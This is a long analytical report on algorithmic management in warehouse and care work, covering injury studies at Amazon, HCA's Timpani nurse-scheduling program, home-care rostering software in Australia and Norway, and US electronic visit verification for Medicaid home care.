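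A study in the journal *ILR Review* in April 2025 found that severe injuries were 40 per cent lower at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, while minor injuries linked to repetitive movement were 77 per cent higher. These figures come from IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Ars Technica. If traditional sites have more than about one such minor injury for every two severe ones, the overall injury rate would be higher at robotic sites. That could explain why a union coalition, the Strategic Organizing Center, found higher overall rates at those sites in 2017–2020.

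The coalition also received nearly 1,000 responses to an online survey of Amazon workers in 2021. Respondents said robots had sped up the work and raised the risk of injury, though people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The *ILR Review* researchers also analysed Reddit posts, in which workers described robotic sites as easier on the body but more mentally tiring.

On its news site, Amazon presented a new set of coordinated robotic arms as a way to reduce repetitive tasks (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). By February 2026 it had stopped using the arms in its operations, though it said it would keep using the underlying technology.

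High turnover could also raise injury rates, if new workers get hurt more often. Amazon's trial of more frequent safety meetings focused on people in their first six months, and the company concluded that the meetings reduced their musculoskeletal injuries. But turnover may result from the pace of work. If a high target drives out experienced workers, adjusting for experience will hide part of the target's harm.

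Regulators have mostly examined how Amazon designs its jobs. OSHA found ergonomic hazards at more than a dozen of its warehouses and recommended fewer repetitions at several sites. At a warehouse in Deltona, Florida, inspectors judged the risk high in all four jobs they assessed. OSHA based these findings on how workers lifted, bent and twisted, and did not compare injuries under different work-rate targets.

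Washington State accused Amazon of knowingly putting workers at risk. A judge dismissed the case after six weeks of testimony, finding that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and Amazon says it also won the appeal. The ruling does not prove that the pace is safe, but it shows that the argument that it is hazardous is open to serious challenge. In New York, workers have since secured a state investigation of their warehouse, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

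None of these studies changed only the target and then counted injuries. Together, they indicate that picking at Amazon's usual volume probably injures some people who would have stayed well at a lower volume. The evidence is weaker on whether the target itself, or the threat of a warning, adds to the harm.

### Strain without injury

Measured work can also wear people out without injuring them. Eurofound's study of EU employees links performance monitoring to exhaustion and to conflict between work and family life. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in a Scandinavian health journal, summarises a review of 39 studies with mostly similar findings.

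In a survey of 27,250 EU workers, each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with 21 per cent more psychosocial risks, such as time pressure, and 16.5 per cent more health problems. Among 5,141 workers surveyed in Nordic countries, stress was nearly twice as high in workplaces that used algorithmic management intensively as in those without it.

Neither Eurofound's study nor the editorial shows causation. A short-staffed hospital may buy monitoring software because it is struggling, and its nurses would be exhausted anyway. Exhausted people may also notice, and therefore report, more monitoring. Bowdler and colleagues call for studies that follow workers over time. They also point out that researchers have no standard way to measure how intensively an employer uses these systems, so it is hard to say what a "one-unit increase" would mean on a particular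 ward.

Strain may still be one cause of injury. Soteria's team suspected that injuries were more common after warnings because workers were stressed and afraid of losing their jobs.

### What carries over to care

The warehouse figures don't apply directly to care. A picker makes more than 2,000 similar movements in a shift, while a home carer might make ten visits. The heaviest thing a carer lifts is a person, who may slip or grab her without warning, so a single bad lift is probably more dangerous to her than thousands of light ones. Strain is the more likely harm for a nurse whose employer times her phone calls.

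Hurrying probably leads carers to skip precautions, as it does Amazon workers. Amazon tells staff to lift heavy items in pairs, and a care plan may similarly require two carers or a hoist. A carer who is running late can save several minutes by lifting the client alone. Sending two carers to fewer visits could free a lot of staff time in England, but it would add to this risk if planners misjudged what a client needed. Software that fills the gaps between visits may also remove time for a sore back to recover, although carers get little rest if they spend those gaps driving.

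An experiment could settle the question in warehouses. Amazon could add the gap of 10 to 15 seconds between shelves at randomly chosen sites, then count every injury at those sites and the others, including minor injuries and those of people who later quit. If about 6.5 workers in 100 have a recordable injury each year, the experiment would need roughly 5,000 workers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in injuries. To detect a fall of 4 per cent, which is closer to Elderwand's lower figure, it would need nearly 140,000 in each. Both group sizes would have to be larger in practice, because people at the same site share many of the same risks.

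Few home care agencies have 5,000 carers, but a payer sets visit lengths for many agencies at once. If it lengthened visits in some areas a year before others, researchers could compare carers' injuries between the two groups of areas during that year. They would need records of how long each visit lasted, how many carers attended and whether the home had a hoist. They would also have to ask self-employed carers about their injuries, since no employer keeps a log for them.

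## Do software-made rosters unsettle workers' hours and clients' care?

Nurses and home carers also object to what software does to their hours. The most public dispute is over Timpani, the scheduling program used by HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States. HCA developed Timpani with Palantir, a data analytics company whose work for US immigration authorities is a separate reason for some of the protests.

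### How Timpani builds a schedule

HCA Healthcare's scheduling program, Timpani, combines a forecast of patient numbers with a profile of each nurse's possible roles and scheduling preferences. It generates a schedule, which a manager then reviews, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. HCA's own *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) adds that the program runs millions of scenarios to find a suitable mix of experience and licences. Nurses enter requests and pick up extra shifts on a phone app. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*, an HCA employee says Timpani also advises managers on staffing once the schedule is out.

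HCA started using Timpani at nine sites in 2023. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* reports that nearly 80 hospitals use it. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish, gives the company's figure of more than 130. The figures probably differ because the lower one is older.

Scheduling software saves managers a lot of time. Becker's Hospital Review reported that HCA managers at a Palantir customer event said making a schedule had taken 10 to 20 hours a month and now took one. The earlier figure is plausible, because *Making scheduling easier, more flexible for RNs and managers* (2026), from UCHealth, another American hospital group, puts the same job at up to 12 to 20 hours every six weeks. Schlosser, the HCA executive in charge of digital projects, reports a smaller saving of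 two to three hours per scheduling cycle in *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, for a tool that appears to be Timpani.

### Requests, red days and junior shifts

Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises nurses' complaints about the scheduling program Timpani, which Wired published in October 2026. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, said she had requested 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months and that the program gave her a different shift more than half the time, often putting her on several days in a row. Five nurses at other sites said that Timpani often scheduled too few nurses or too few experienced ones, particularly on Sundays, and that they now spent more time trying to swap shifts or appeal.

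HCA, by contrast, said in 2025 that Timpani met 98 per cent of nurses' requests for days off. It has since told Wired that nurses are scheduled, on average, on 1 per cent of their "red days", the days they ask to have off.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a request to have a particular day off is much easier to grant than a request to work a particular day. If Retzloff works a full-time pattern of three 12-hour shifts a week, she has about 52 shifts in four months. Her 50 requests would then have covered nearly her whole schedule, and a ward can't let everyone choose every shift. But a nurse could have all her red days honoured and still work a pattern she finds exhausting, so HCA's figure doesn't refute Retzloff's complaint.

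Some sites may also refuse far more requests than the 1 per cent average. If each request has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a nurse who asks for 50 days off in a year has about a 40 per cent chance of having to work on at least one of them. Even a nurse who asks for 200 has a 13 per cent chance of getting them all. Lee Barker, a nurse at an HCA psychiatric centre in Missouri, told Wired that essentially every nurse there had worked a red day less than a year after Timpani arrived. If that is right, the centre probably refuses more requests than the average, or its nurses make unusually many. Figures for each site would show which explanation is correct.

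HCA's measure of experience has a similar problem. Schlosser has written that over 98 per cent of schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences". Retzloff, who has ten years' experience, described recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior. She had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided these colleagues through milder cases. A rule that requires at least one experienced nurse would count those shifts as mixed. A stricter rule might require two, or one for every two juniors.

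*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, draws on focus groups with nurses and reports a second set of complaints. Wells also helped interview the gig nurses. According to El Financiero, some nurses said that the software had made them work six days in a row, which would be 72 hours if they worked 12-hour shifts. A limit on consecutive days is one of the easiest rules to program, and the scheduling tool in Toronto's care homes had a similar one. So a run of six days suggests that nobody at HCA set a lower limit, or that a manager could override it.

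Most of the named critics are union leaders, and their unions are campaigning against Timpani or bargaining over it. National Nurses United represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses, but another union, 1199SEIU, raised much the same complaints in contract talks with 19 HCA hospitals in Florida. According to 1199SEIU's *Workers Address Affordability Crisis & AI Overreach To Kick Off Contract Negotiations* (2026), workers there also lost wages when they were taken off the schedule, and were refused paid leave. Because the two unions report similar problems, the problems are probably real at a number of hospitals, but these reports don't show how many of HCA's nurses have them or whether they had fewer under the old schedules.

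### Who decides how many nurses a shift has

Critics say Timpani is meant to cut staff. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that HCA nurses planned a protest in Tampa on 2 December 2026 for this reason. HCA's spokesperson told Wired that the criticism misrepresents the tool, and that the company wants enough caregivers with the right skills while also considering nurses' preferences.

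A forecast alone can't decide how many nurses a ward needs, because the hospital chooses how many patients to assign to each nurse. If a program expects 24 patients, the shift needs six nurses when the hospital wants one for every four patients, but only four when it accepts one for every six. Moving to the looser standard removes two nurses from the shift without any change to the software. A bad forecast can also leave a shift short. If 28 patients arrive, a hospital using the stricter standard needs a seventh nurse. And if that hospital has only five nurses available, the shift will be short whoever writes the schedule.

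HCA hospitals without Timpani have staffing complaints too. Hannah Drummond, a nurse at one in North Carolina, told the US Senate that management kept the hospital short of staff on purpose and that patients had died as a result. Her testimony is one side of a bitter dispute, but it describes the same harm that nurses elsewhere attribute to Timpani. Some evidence against the software is also second-hand. Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital* (2026) reports that Rebecca Speas, a nurse at HCA's Mission Hospital, said Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew". A spokesperson told 828newsNOW that Mission does not use Timpani, so Speas was presumably passing on what colleagues elsewhere had said.

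The same spokesperson said that the tool "does not make scheduling decisions" and that nurse leaders use it as a resource. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could at first edit the schedules, but that managers must now send problem shifts to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without talking to the nurses. National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* calls this team "an anonymous office". If the Nashville team includes nursing leaders, HCA's statement could be true and the nurses' complaint could also be fair, because the person making the final decision might never have met the nurse or seen the ward.

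A local manager knows things that nobody has typed into a profile. She may know that two nurses work badly together, or that one has a mother in hospital. Moving appeals to another city loses this knowledge, even if the program is excellent. The move also makes favouritism harder, which some nurses may welcome.

### Shorter days and longer drives in Australian home care

Home carers can lose paid hours when they are rostered badly, whereas a hospital nurse given the wrong shift is usually still paid for 12 hours. *Failed AI rosters in aged care* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, The Guardian, reports the United Workers Union's evidence on this to an Australian parliamentary committee on artificial intelligence. Home care workers said that AI-driven rosters gave them as little as one hour of work a day, or five hours a week, although they had to keep large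 blocks of time free. They also described frequent cancellations and many roster changes, often daily.

Teresa Hetherington, a carer in New South Wales, used to have regular clients within 20 kilometres of her home. She now travels up to 40 kilometres, usually to people she doesn't know. Driving 40 kilometres each way at 60 kilometres an hour for a single one-hour visit would take 80 minutes.

The union also surveyed its members about AI and their jobs. Nineteen per cent reported changes to their shifts, rosters or hours, 20 per cent reported less predictable hours, and 15 per cent said they had been given less work or refused shifts. These figures may cover the union's wider membership, and the figures for home carers alone could be much higher or lower. Members with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. The survey therefore adds little to the carers' own accounts, which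 describe specific changes.

Another union, the Health Services Union (HSU), has complained about rostering software from a company called Biarri, which the provider Uniting was introducing to schedule home visits. In April 2026, Uniting told staff that it expected problems while it improved the data the program used, according to HSU's *Biarri rostering system update at Home & Community Care ACT* (2026). Staff could ask for exemptions for clients who needed special consideration. A week later, HSU's *Uniting’s Biarri Rostering Tool* (2026) reported long drives, poor continuity and trouble for clients with special care needs in several regions.

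By late June, HSU's *Issues persist with the Biarri Rostering System* (2026) had added two problems to the list: more "broken shifts", which split a working day into separate parts, and visits so close together that carers had no room for a 30-minute meal break. Uniting's managers acknowledged that the change had been difficult and said they were working on the problems. Their acknowledgement is useful evidence because they had the least reason to exaggerate the difficulties. It doesn't show whether the problems will last, since two months is a short time for a large provider to clean up its records.

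Longer drives are a strange result, because this kind of software is usually meant to shorten them. Bad data could explain it. If the program has the wrong address for a carer, or has no record that she works on Thursdays, it will assign someone from further away.

The objective function could also leave out part of the journey. Suppose one roster has a carer drive 5 kilometres to her first client, 30 between clients and 5 home, 40 in all. Another has her drive 25 kilometres to her first client, 20 between clients and 25 home, 70 in all. A program that counts only the travel between clients will choose the second roster because 20 is less than 30. An employer that doesn't pay for the drive to and from home might not notice the difference. This would fit the HSU's complaint about greater distances to first and last clients. But the union says travel between clients has grown too, which suggests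 that the cause is in the data or in a goal that the program weights more heavily than travel.

One such goal is to cut the wage bill. CareMaster (2025), an Australian software company, advertises that its roster optimiser reduces care providers' payroll costs by an average of 16 per cent. Some of that might come from less overtime or better use of staff already on shift. If it all came from paying for fewer hours at the same rate, a carer on 25 hours a week would drop to 21. Missed meal breaks are also easy to explain if the program penalises rosters that skip lunch but doesn't rule them out.

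Scheduling software can help clients when a carer calls in sick. Schedulers at ECH, the Australian provider that halved its morning rescheduling time, used to spend an average of about eight minutes filling each gap and now spend less than four (Tarre, 2026, *AI scheduling tool cuts aged care rostering delays*). The period of disruption fell from two hours to under one. A client waiting for help to get out of bed benefits from a faster replacement, provided the office tells her who is coming. These figures come from the vendor and don't show whether clients knew the replacement carers.

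### The trial in Trondheim

The Brundalen nursing home in Trondheim, Norway, had good reason to want software to make its rosters. Work on each year's roster begins well before the summer holidays and goes through several rounds before the home approves it in mid-November. On one ward, the roster has to cover every day, evening and night for 25 employees, who each have their own wishes, while complying with the law and union agreements and putting qualified staff on every shift.

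In March 2025 the nursing home joined a project to have AI draft the next year's roster. Heyerdahl (2026), in *Slik gikk det da sykehjemmet testet KI-turnus*, reports the outcome for a Norwegian trade union news site. Most staff were positive at first. Waheid Rezai, a care worker and union representative, presented the project to his colleagues and told them it was important to be open to it. He later called the AI's roster "catastrophic".

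His verdict is more persuasive than most because he had promoted the trial and was not defending an old system he preferred. But it is still one person's description of one roster, so a future buyer can't use it to predict how another program would do.

The same ward liked an earlier AI tool, Synplan, which it tested in 2024. Synplan uses five years of sickness absence data to predict how many people will be off on a given day. May Helen Solum, the ward manager, showed Heyerdahl a day shift with six people where the tool suggested seven. Synplan gives her a forecast she couldn't easily work out herself, and she decides what to do about it. In her summer plan she had added staff to some shifts because she knew a colleague would be on partial sick leave. No program could have predicted that leave from old records, although she could have entered it.

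A forecast like this can also help the staff, because a manager can use it to justify asking for a seventh person. Her employer may use a forecast of patient numbers, which relies on much the same mathematics, to justify sending someone home.

### What unstable hours do to workers

None of these cases has a comparison group. Better studies exist of the effects of unstable hours, whether or not software caused them. Alon Bergman, Guy David and Hummy Song, in *“I Quit”* (2023), analysed the work records of American home health nurses and found that nurses with more volatile schedules were more likely to quit. This gives agencies a self-interested reason to keep schedules stable, since they must replace every nurse who leaves, and her clients must get used to somebody new. If a program reshuffles visits every day to cut travel, the agency could spend more on recruitment than it saves on driving.

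A trial at the clothing chain Gap gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, though from shops rather than care work. Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues randomly chose some of 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago to adopt steadier schedules, as they report in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (2018). Managers in those stores kept shift start and end times more consistent, gave some part-time staff a more reliable number of hours, and let workers swap shifts through an app. Median sales rose by 7 per cent and sales per hour of labour by 5 per cent compared with the other stores.

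The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It does show that steadier hours needn't cost an employer money, at least where experienced staff sell more. A home care agency can't expect the same kind of gain, because the payer fixes what it earns from a visit. The agency's savings would have to come from lower turnover and fewer missed visits.

The researchers also found that much of the instability in hours came from head office's late changes to deliveries and promotions, although managers usually blame changing customer numbers. Similar causes exist in care. If a hospital discharges three people on a Friday afternoon without warning, the home care agency has to rebuild its weekend roster, and the carers see only that the app has changed their shifts again.

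### What unfamiliar carers do to clients

One of the union's witnesses in Australia, a carer, said a client had told her she was the 52nd to visit. Her account doesn't include how long that took. In McDermott's English example, a client was due to see nine different workers in five days. At nine new workers a week, she would reach 52 in about six weeks. So a very high number of carers doesn't prove that an algorithm sent them.

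It can still harm clients. Another carer described a client who wakes at seven and sits in her chair without knowing who will come or when, so she can't plan her day. Hetherington raised a safety concern. Part of her job is to notice when a client is getting worse, and she finds this much harder with someone she has never met and may not see again. For example, a carer who doesn't know that Mrs Jones normally walks to the door may find her in bed and think that she always stays there.

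In *The effect of workforce assignment on performance* (2018), Guy David and Kunhee Lucy Kim studied American patients who received nursing visits at home after leaving hospital. They estimated that a single handoff from one nurse to another raised a patient's chance of returning to hospital within 30 days by 16 per cent. If 15 in 100 patients would otherwise have returned, a handoff would raise that to about 17.

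Sicker patients may have more nurses simply because they need more visits, which would make handoffs look more dangerous than they are. David and Kim therefore used handoffs that happened because the usual nurse was unavailable, which has little to do with how ill the patient is. This method is much better than simply comparing patients who had many nurses with those who had few.

Their result applies most directly to nursing after a hospital stay. A carer who helps with washing and breakfast makes fewer medical decisions, so a change of carer may harm the client's health less. It may harm their dignity more, which readmission rates don't measure, because few people want a different stranger to undress them every morning.

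Keeping the same carer can also mean a longer drive or a later visit, and some clients would rather see an unfamiliar carer at eight than their usual one at eleven. Uniting allows for such differences through a right to ask for an exemption. But if many clients get exemptions, the program can rearrange fewer visits, and carers and clients without them may face more of the changes.

### Separating software, settings and short staffing

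The cases suggest that different complaints have different causes. Short hours in Australian home care depend heavily on employment terms, because an algorithm can offer a carer one hour of work only if her employer hasn't guaranteed her more. Missed meal breaks and runs of six working days seem to result from the software's settings, since a program can rule out both. Uniting itself expected trouble from poor data, which is a fault in how it introduced the software. Understaffed shifts could come from a bad forecast, a low staffing standard or a lack of nurses, and the evidence from HCA isn't enough to tell which.

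Software most clearly changes rostering through its speed and scale. A manager with a spreadsheet could not rearrange hundreds of visits every day, and if she ignored requests, she would do so on only one ward. When a company uses the same program at 130 hospitals, a good or bad setting can affect all of them at once. That gives nurses reason to want better settings as well as to distrust the program.

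Hospitals could learn a lot without a new trial by remaking a past month's roster in different ways. Suppose a ward has 20 nurses and needs 12 of them on a Sunday. Ten ask for that day off. At most eight can have it, so at least two of the ten must work. If the program's roster had five of them working, three of those refusals were avoidable, unless rest rules or skill requirements made them necessary. With two more nurses willing to work that day, the ward could have granted every request.

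| Who makes the roster | Settings | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| The program | As used that month | 20 |
| An experienced manager | The same rules | 20 |
| The program | More weight on requests | 20 |
| The program | As used that month | 22 |

If the manager refused only two requests under the same rules, the program or its data would be at fault. If the program also refused only two once requests were given more weight, its settings would be the likely cause. If refusals fell only when the ward had 22 nurses, short staffing would be the problem. The manager's own priorities would affect her roster, so several managers should each make one without seeing the program's.

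This exercise needs the old requests, forecasts and staff lists. In July 2026 Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company, alleging that it had fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. Bot Mutiny reports her claim that HCA routinely deleted the data the program used to build schedules, making it impossible to audit how well the program worked. HCA had not formally responded in court by early October. If she is right, the company may lack the data to prove its own claims about the software or disprove the nurses' claims.

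Remaking old rosters can't show whether nurses sleep better or stay longer. To find out, an employer would have to introduce the program at randomly chosen sites first, or run it with different settings at different sites. HCA introduced Timpani in waves, so it could have randomised the order. If 20 per cent of nurses quit each year, a trial would need roughly 1,450 nurses in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 16 per cent. It would need more in practice, because nurses at one hospital share the same managers and local job market. HCA has 100,000 nurses, so it could easily run a trial that large. A home care provider the size of Uniting could run a similar trial region by region, counting both how many carers leave and how many different carers each client sees.

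## Does tracking home visits stop fraud, and who bears the cost?

Electronic visit verification (EVV) is meant to prove to the payer that a carer visited a client. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made EVV compulsory for Medicaid-funded personal care, and later for home health care such as nursing. If a state doesn't comply, the federal government can cut the share it pays towards those services by up to one percentage point.

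The Act requires a system to verify six items: the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the times it began and ended. Many disabled clients object that these items also describe their own lives.

### From clock-in to payment

HHS OIG's *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (2026), an audit by the US health department's inspectors, describes how carers there record home visits. When a carer arrives, she opens an app, chooses the client and the service, and starts the visit. She can phone an automated line instead. The system uses GPS or caller ID to identify the client. She repeats the process when she leaves. If the phone fails or she forgets to check out, she gives the details to her agency, which enters them afterwards.

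The software raises an "exception" when an item is missing or looks wrong. Kansas has two kinds, according to HHS OIG's *Kansas's Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved* (2024). A critical exception, such as a client having used up her authorised hours, blocks payment until somebody fixes it. An informational exception, such as a check-in away from the client's home, is only a warning. Many systems define "away" with a geofence, a boundary the software draws around the home.

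The agency bills Colorado separately. The state's payment system then checks for a visit record with the same agency, client, service and date, and should reject the bill if there is none.

### What federal law leaves to the states

The Act requires a record of each visit's location but doesn't require GPS, and The Colorado Sun reports that Colorado lets carers check in by telephone instead. The Act also doesn't require voice recognition, set the width of a geofence or limit manual entries. Clients don't need a phone or an internet connection, according to *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* (2026), a set of slides for care providers from the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association.

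Some states flag every location outside the home, while others let carers or clients enter places they plan to visit, according to the labour law blog OnLabor. For *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (2021), Miller, Breslin and Chapman of the University of California, San Francisco, interviewed 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas. Several people in Illinois said workers had to sign out before taking a client anywhere and sign in again on arrival. One worker with a government-issued phone had to be within 100 feet of a set point to clock in.

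### The case for checking

Home care takes place in private, and a client with dementia may be unable to report that her carer never came. Between late 2012 and 2016, federal inspectors opened more than 200 investigations into fraud and patient harm or neglect in personal care, and pressed for tighter controls.

Live check-ins can protect the client as well as the payer. One Colorado agency told the inspectors that it could watch check-ins in real time and follow up with carers whose location didn't match the client's home. Some of the people Miller and colleagues interviewed thought EVV encouraged carers to turn up on time, especially for older clients with cognitive problems. They also found it more accurate than paper timesheets when it worked. HCAOA (2026), a home care employers' association, wants payers to use the records to identify unusual billing. These are good reasons to record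 visits, but they don't show how many missed visits EVV prevents.

The inspectors' first two EVV audits, of Kansas and Colorado, are the best evidence of how the systems perform. A "bill" in this table may cover several visits.

| | Kansas, 2021–22 | Colorado, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills sampled | 105 | 160 |
| Sampled bills with visits the agency entered by hand | 4 | 62 |
| Estimated share of all bills that broke EVV rules | 9% | 52% |
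| Sampled bills at least partly ineligible for payment | 30 | 39 |

Kansas followed the tracking rules much better, yet its bills were no more reliable. The comparison is rough, because the auditors found different kinds of error in the two states. A location check can't catch the most common error in Kansas, which was work outside the client's care plan, such as cooking for someone whose plan didn't include meals. One Kansas bill listed only bathing for a visit of 5 hours and 48 minutes, when the plan allowed 15 minutes a day. The carer may well have been there the whole time, doing whatever the client needed.

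Every sampled record in Kansas also carried a warning, because the state didn't require agencies to use the system's scheduling function. Many agencies approved bills in bulk as long as nothing blocked payment, so they could easily miss a warning that mattered. The state has since carried out all the inspectors' recommendations, according to HHS OIG's tracking page, *Kansas's Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved*.

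An agency in Colorado claimed 3,876 units of 15 minutes for eight days of care, or about 121 hours a day, and the state paid. The state's system had matched bills to visits by date without checking how long the visits lasted. Timesheets supported about five hours a day. The agency said that delays in renewing clients' eligibility had held up its bills from September 2023 to March 2024, and that it had then billed for all the earlier care under March dates. The care may have been real despite the false dates, since at five hours a day the bill would cover about 193 days, and those seven months contain about 210.

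In another Colorado case, GPS placed a carer at the client's home on five days in a row, but a different carer had signed the timesheets. The agency said the first carer had car trouble and the second had filled in. If so, somebody probably used the absent carer's login, and the system verified a phone's location under the wrong carer's name.

The inspectors estimated that Colorado paid at least $15.7 million in ineligible claims, about 5 per cent of the spending they examined. Ineligible claims are not necessarily fraudulent, and the most common payment error in the sample was a missing or incomplete background check. State officials said the audit found no fraud or intentional misuse, according to The Denver Gazette (2026).

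The state also argued that 160 bills were too few to represent 1.3 million. This objection is weak, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size. Allowing for their margin of error, the inspectors estimated that between 45 and 60 per cent of bills broke EVV rules. The state's complaint that a few unusual agencies distorted the sample is stronger for the money estimate, since one agency submitted six of the 14 bills with excess hours.

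### Has it saved money?

Nobody has produced a sound estimate of how much fraud EVV has prevented or how much money it has saved. The Congressional Budget Office forecast that EVV would save $290 million over ten years, or about $6 a year for each of the 4.8 million people whose care it affects.

Fraud convictions give a hint of whether tracking stops fraud. KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026), from an American health policy organisation, reports 298 convictions involving personal care attendants in 2024, or 36 per cent of all convictions by Medicaid fraud units. From 2015 to 2022 the average was well over 400 a year, or 43 per cent. If the earlier average was 430, convictions involving attendants fell by about 31 per cent and all others by only about 7 per cent, so something probably changed in personal care in particular.

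The amount of fraud may not explain the 2024 conviction figure. Prosecutors can take years to convict someone, so the figure may partly reflect visits made before electronic visit verification (EVV) or during the pandemic. Better records could also raise convictions at first by making fraud easier to prove.

Critics of electronic visit verification (EVV) have no better numbers than its supporters. Carr, in *The real story behind electronic visit verification*, argues that fraud is negligible where clients direct their own care and that states spend far more on EVV than such fraud costs. He may be right about the spending, but a fair comparison would also need to include the fraud that EVV deters. Care providers have called for a report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on whether the policy saved money. The health department's inspectors are examining how complete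 the EVV records are and how states use them.

### Late pay and interrupted care

Most of the people Miller and colleagues interviewed described some harm to care. Clients who needed the toilet when their carer arrived sometimes had to wait until she had logged in, which one client described as "sacrificing my need so that they can log in". A worker said that when the clock-out time interrupted a task, she usually signed out and then finished it, which added to her unpaid time. Voice recognition sometimes failed for a client with a speech impairment, so her carer had to use a website instead.

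System errors also delayed wages. In Arkansas, LeDanté Walker bought his carer a phone so she could use the state's app, but her first pay, $900 for two weeks' work, never arrived. He spent his savings to support her. Virginia Eubanks, who reported on the case, describes it in the interview *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects* (McCarty Carino, 2021). The state and its contractor replied that they had solved the problems, but Eubanks said carers were still reporting missing pay weeks later.

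These accounts show what can go wrong but not how often. The San Francisco team recruited partly through unions and disability groups, whose members had reason to be critical. States have also had time to fix some of the early faults, though they haven't fixed all of them. In April 2026, Ohio corrected an error that miscalculated bills when a visit's start and end fell in different time zones, according to the Ohio Department of Medicaid.

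### How a carer's record tracks her client

A GPS check-in records where the carer is, and during a visit that is normally where the client is too. Three shifts a day produce 42 timed locations a week, counting both sign-in and sign-out. One client in the San Francisco study had 108 hours of care a week, nearly two-thirds of the week. If the carer has to sign in again at each stop on an outing, the log will also include places such as a clinic, a church or a friend's house.

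An agency in Arkansas used such a log to question Melissa, who is paid to care for her partner, Kevin. After one of his medical appointments ran late, they stopped for a meal at Pizza Hut and she clocked out there. The agency called the next morning to ask why. The state said geofence messages were only informational, but a carer who gets such a call can't know whether the next outing will cost her wages.

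The National Council on Independent Living, an organisation run by disabled people, surveyed EVV users in 2020. A third said they stayed home more because they feared the system would flag a visit as fraud and their carer would lose pay. The figure may be too high, because the council opposed EVV and people who shared its view may have been more likely to respond. The pandemic was also keeping people at home that year, and respondents may have found it hard to separate the two causes.

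Mateescu's interviews with 20 workers and clients, as well as advocates, support the survey's main point. *Electronic Visit Verification*, Mateescu's report for the research institute Data & Society, found that tracking had a "chilling effect" on the daily lives of disabled and older people. This harm is serious even if it affects far fewer than a third of users, because Medicaid funds this care partly so that people can take part in their communities. DREDF (2018), a disability rights organisation, warned of an atmosphere of "house arrest" before most states had built their systems.

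Clients also worry about what else the data could reveal. Data & Society's *When Verification is Also Surveillance* warns that officials could use the data to reduce people's access to Medicaid. For example, someone might argue that a client who goes out every day needs less help, even though she can go out only because she has a carer.

The log can also be wrong. For 55 of the 160 Colorado bills, the visit record didn't specify an address, and the state's database had filled one in, usually the client's home. A client could therefore lose privacy when the app records her trip to the doctor, and still be listed as at home on a day when she was at work.

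### When the client is the employer

Medicaid clients can get personal care through an agency, which hires and sends the carer, or direct their own care by hiring, training and dismissing carers themselves. Eight of the 12 clients in the San Francisco study directed all their own care, and three combined the two arrangements.

A client who directs her own care knows whether her carer came and approves the timesheets, so EVV mainly repeats her own check. She also bears the consequences when EVV fails. Walker, for example, had to support his carer financially because he would have struggled to replace her. A payer still has some reason to check, because a client and a carer could agree to bill for visits that never happened, or a relative could pressure the client to sign. GPS does little to prevent either, since the carer can clock in at the house and leave.

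Someone who relies on an agency has more to gain from EVV. She may not know who is coming, and the agency earns money from each visit it bills. If she has dementia, the record may be the only independent evidence of a missed visit. The agency benefits too, because it can supervise staff it rarely sees and defend itself against complaints. Carr notes that agencies already used GPS and biometrics as part of their business model. The agency client still has the same interest in keeping her movements private and has less say over the system.

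The audit of Colorado shows this difference. All 50 sampled bills for self-directed care lacked details of the tasks the carer had done, and the inspectors set aside an estimated $45.7 million in federal money until officials decide whether the state may keep it. Colorado replied that its federally approved programme doesn't require such details. Requiring them would help auditors compare the work with the care plan, but people who employ their own carers would have to report each bath and meal to the state.

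### Platforms and cameras in the home

Families and care platforms also monitor carers, sometimes without a payer involved. *Oh, you’re watching me* (2025) studies how care workers experience surveillance on platforms and inside homes. It treats digital monitoring as an extension of the close watch that employers have long kept on domestic workers.

A household camera can reveal rough handling or a skipped wash, which EVV can't. It can also film the client undressed, and it may leave the carer with nowhere to take a private phone call. A client who puts a camera in her own kitchen has chosen to give up some of her own privacy, but a daughter who puts one in her mother's bedroom is deciding for both her mother and the carer.

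### Stricter rules in 2026

The federal government has pressed states to act on home care fraud. In January 2026 it told Minnesota it would withhold at least $515 million a quarter until the state met federal requirements for dealing with fraud. It has also encouraged states to refuse payment when a bill has no matching visit record. Missouri began doing so in April 2026, and Ohio, North Carolina and Texas have similar rules.

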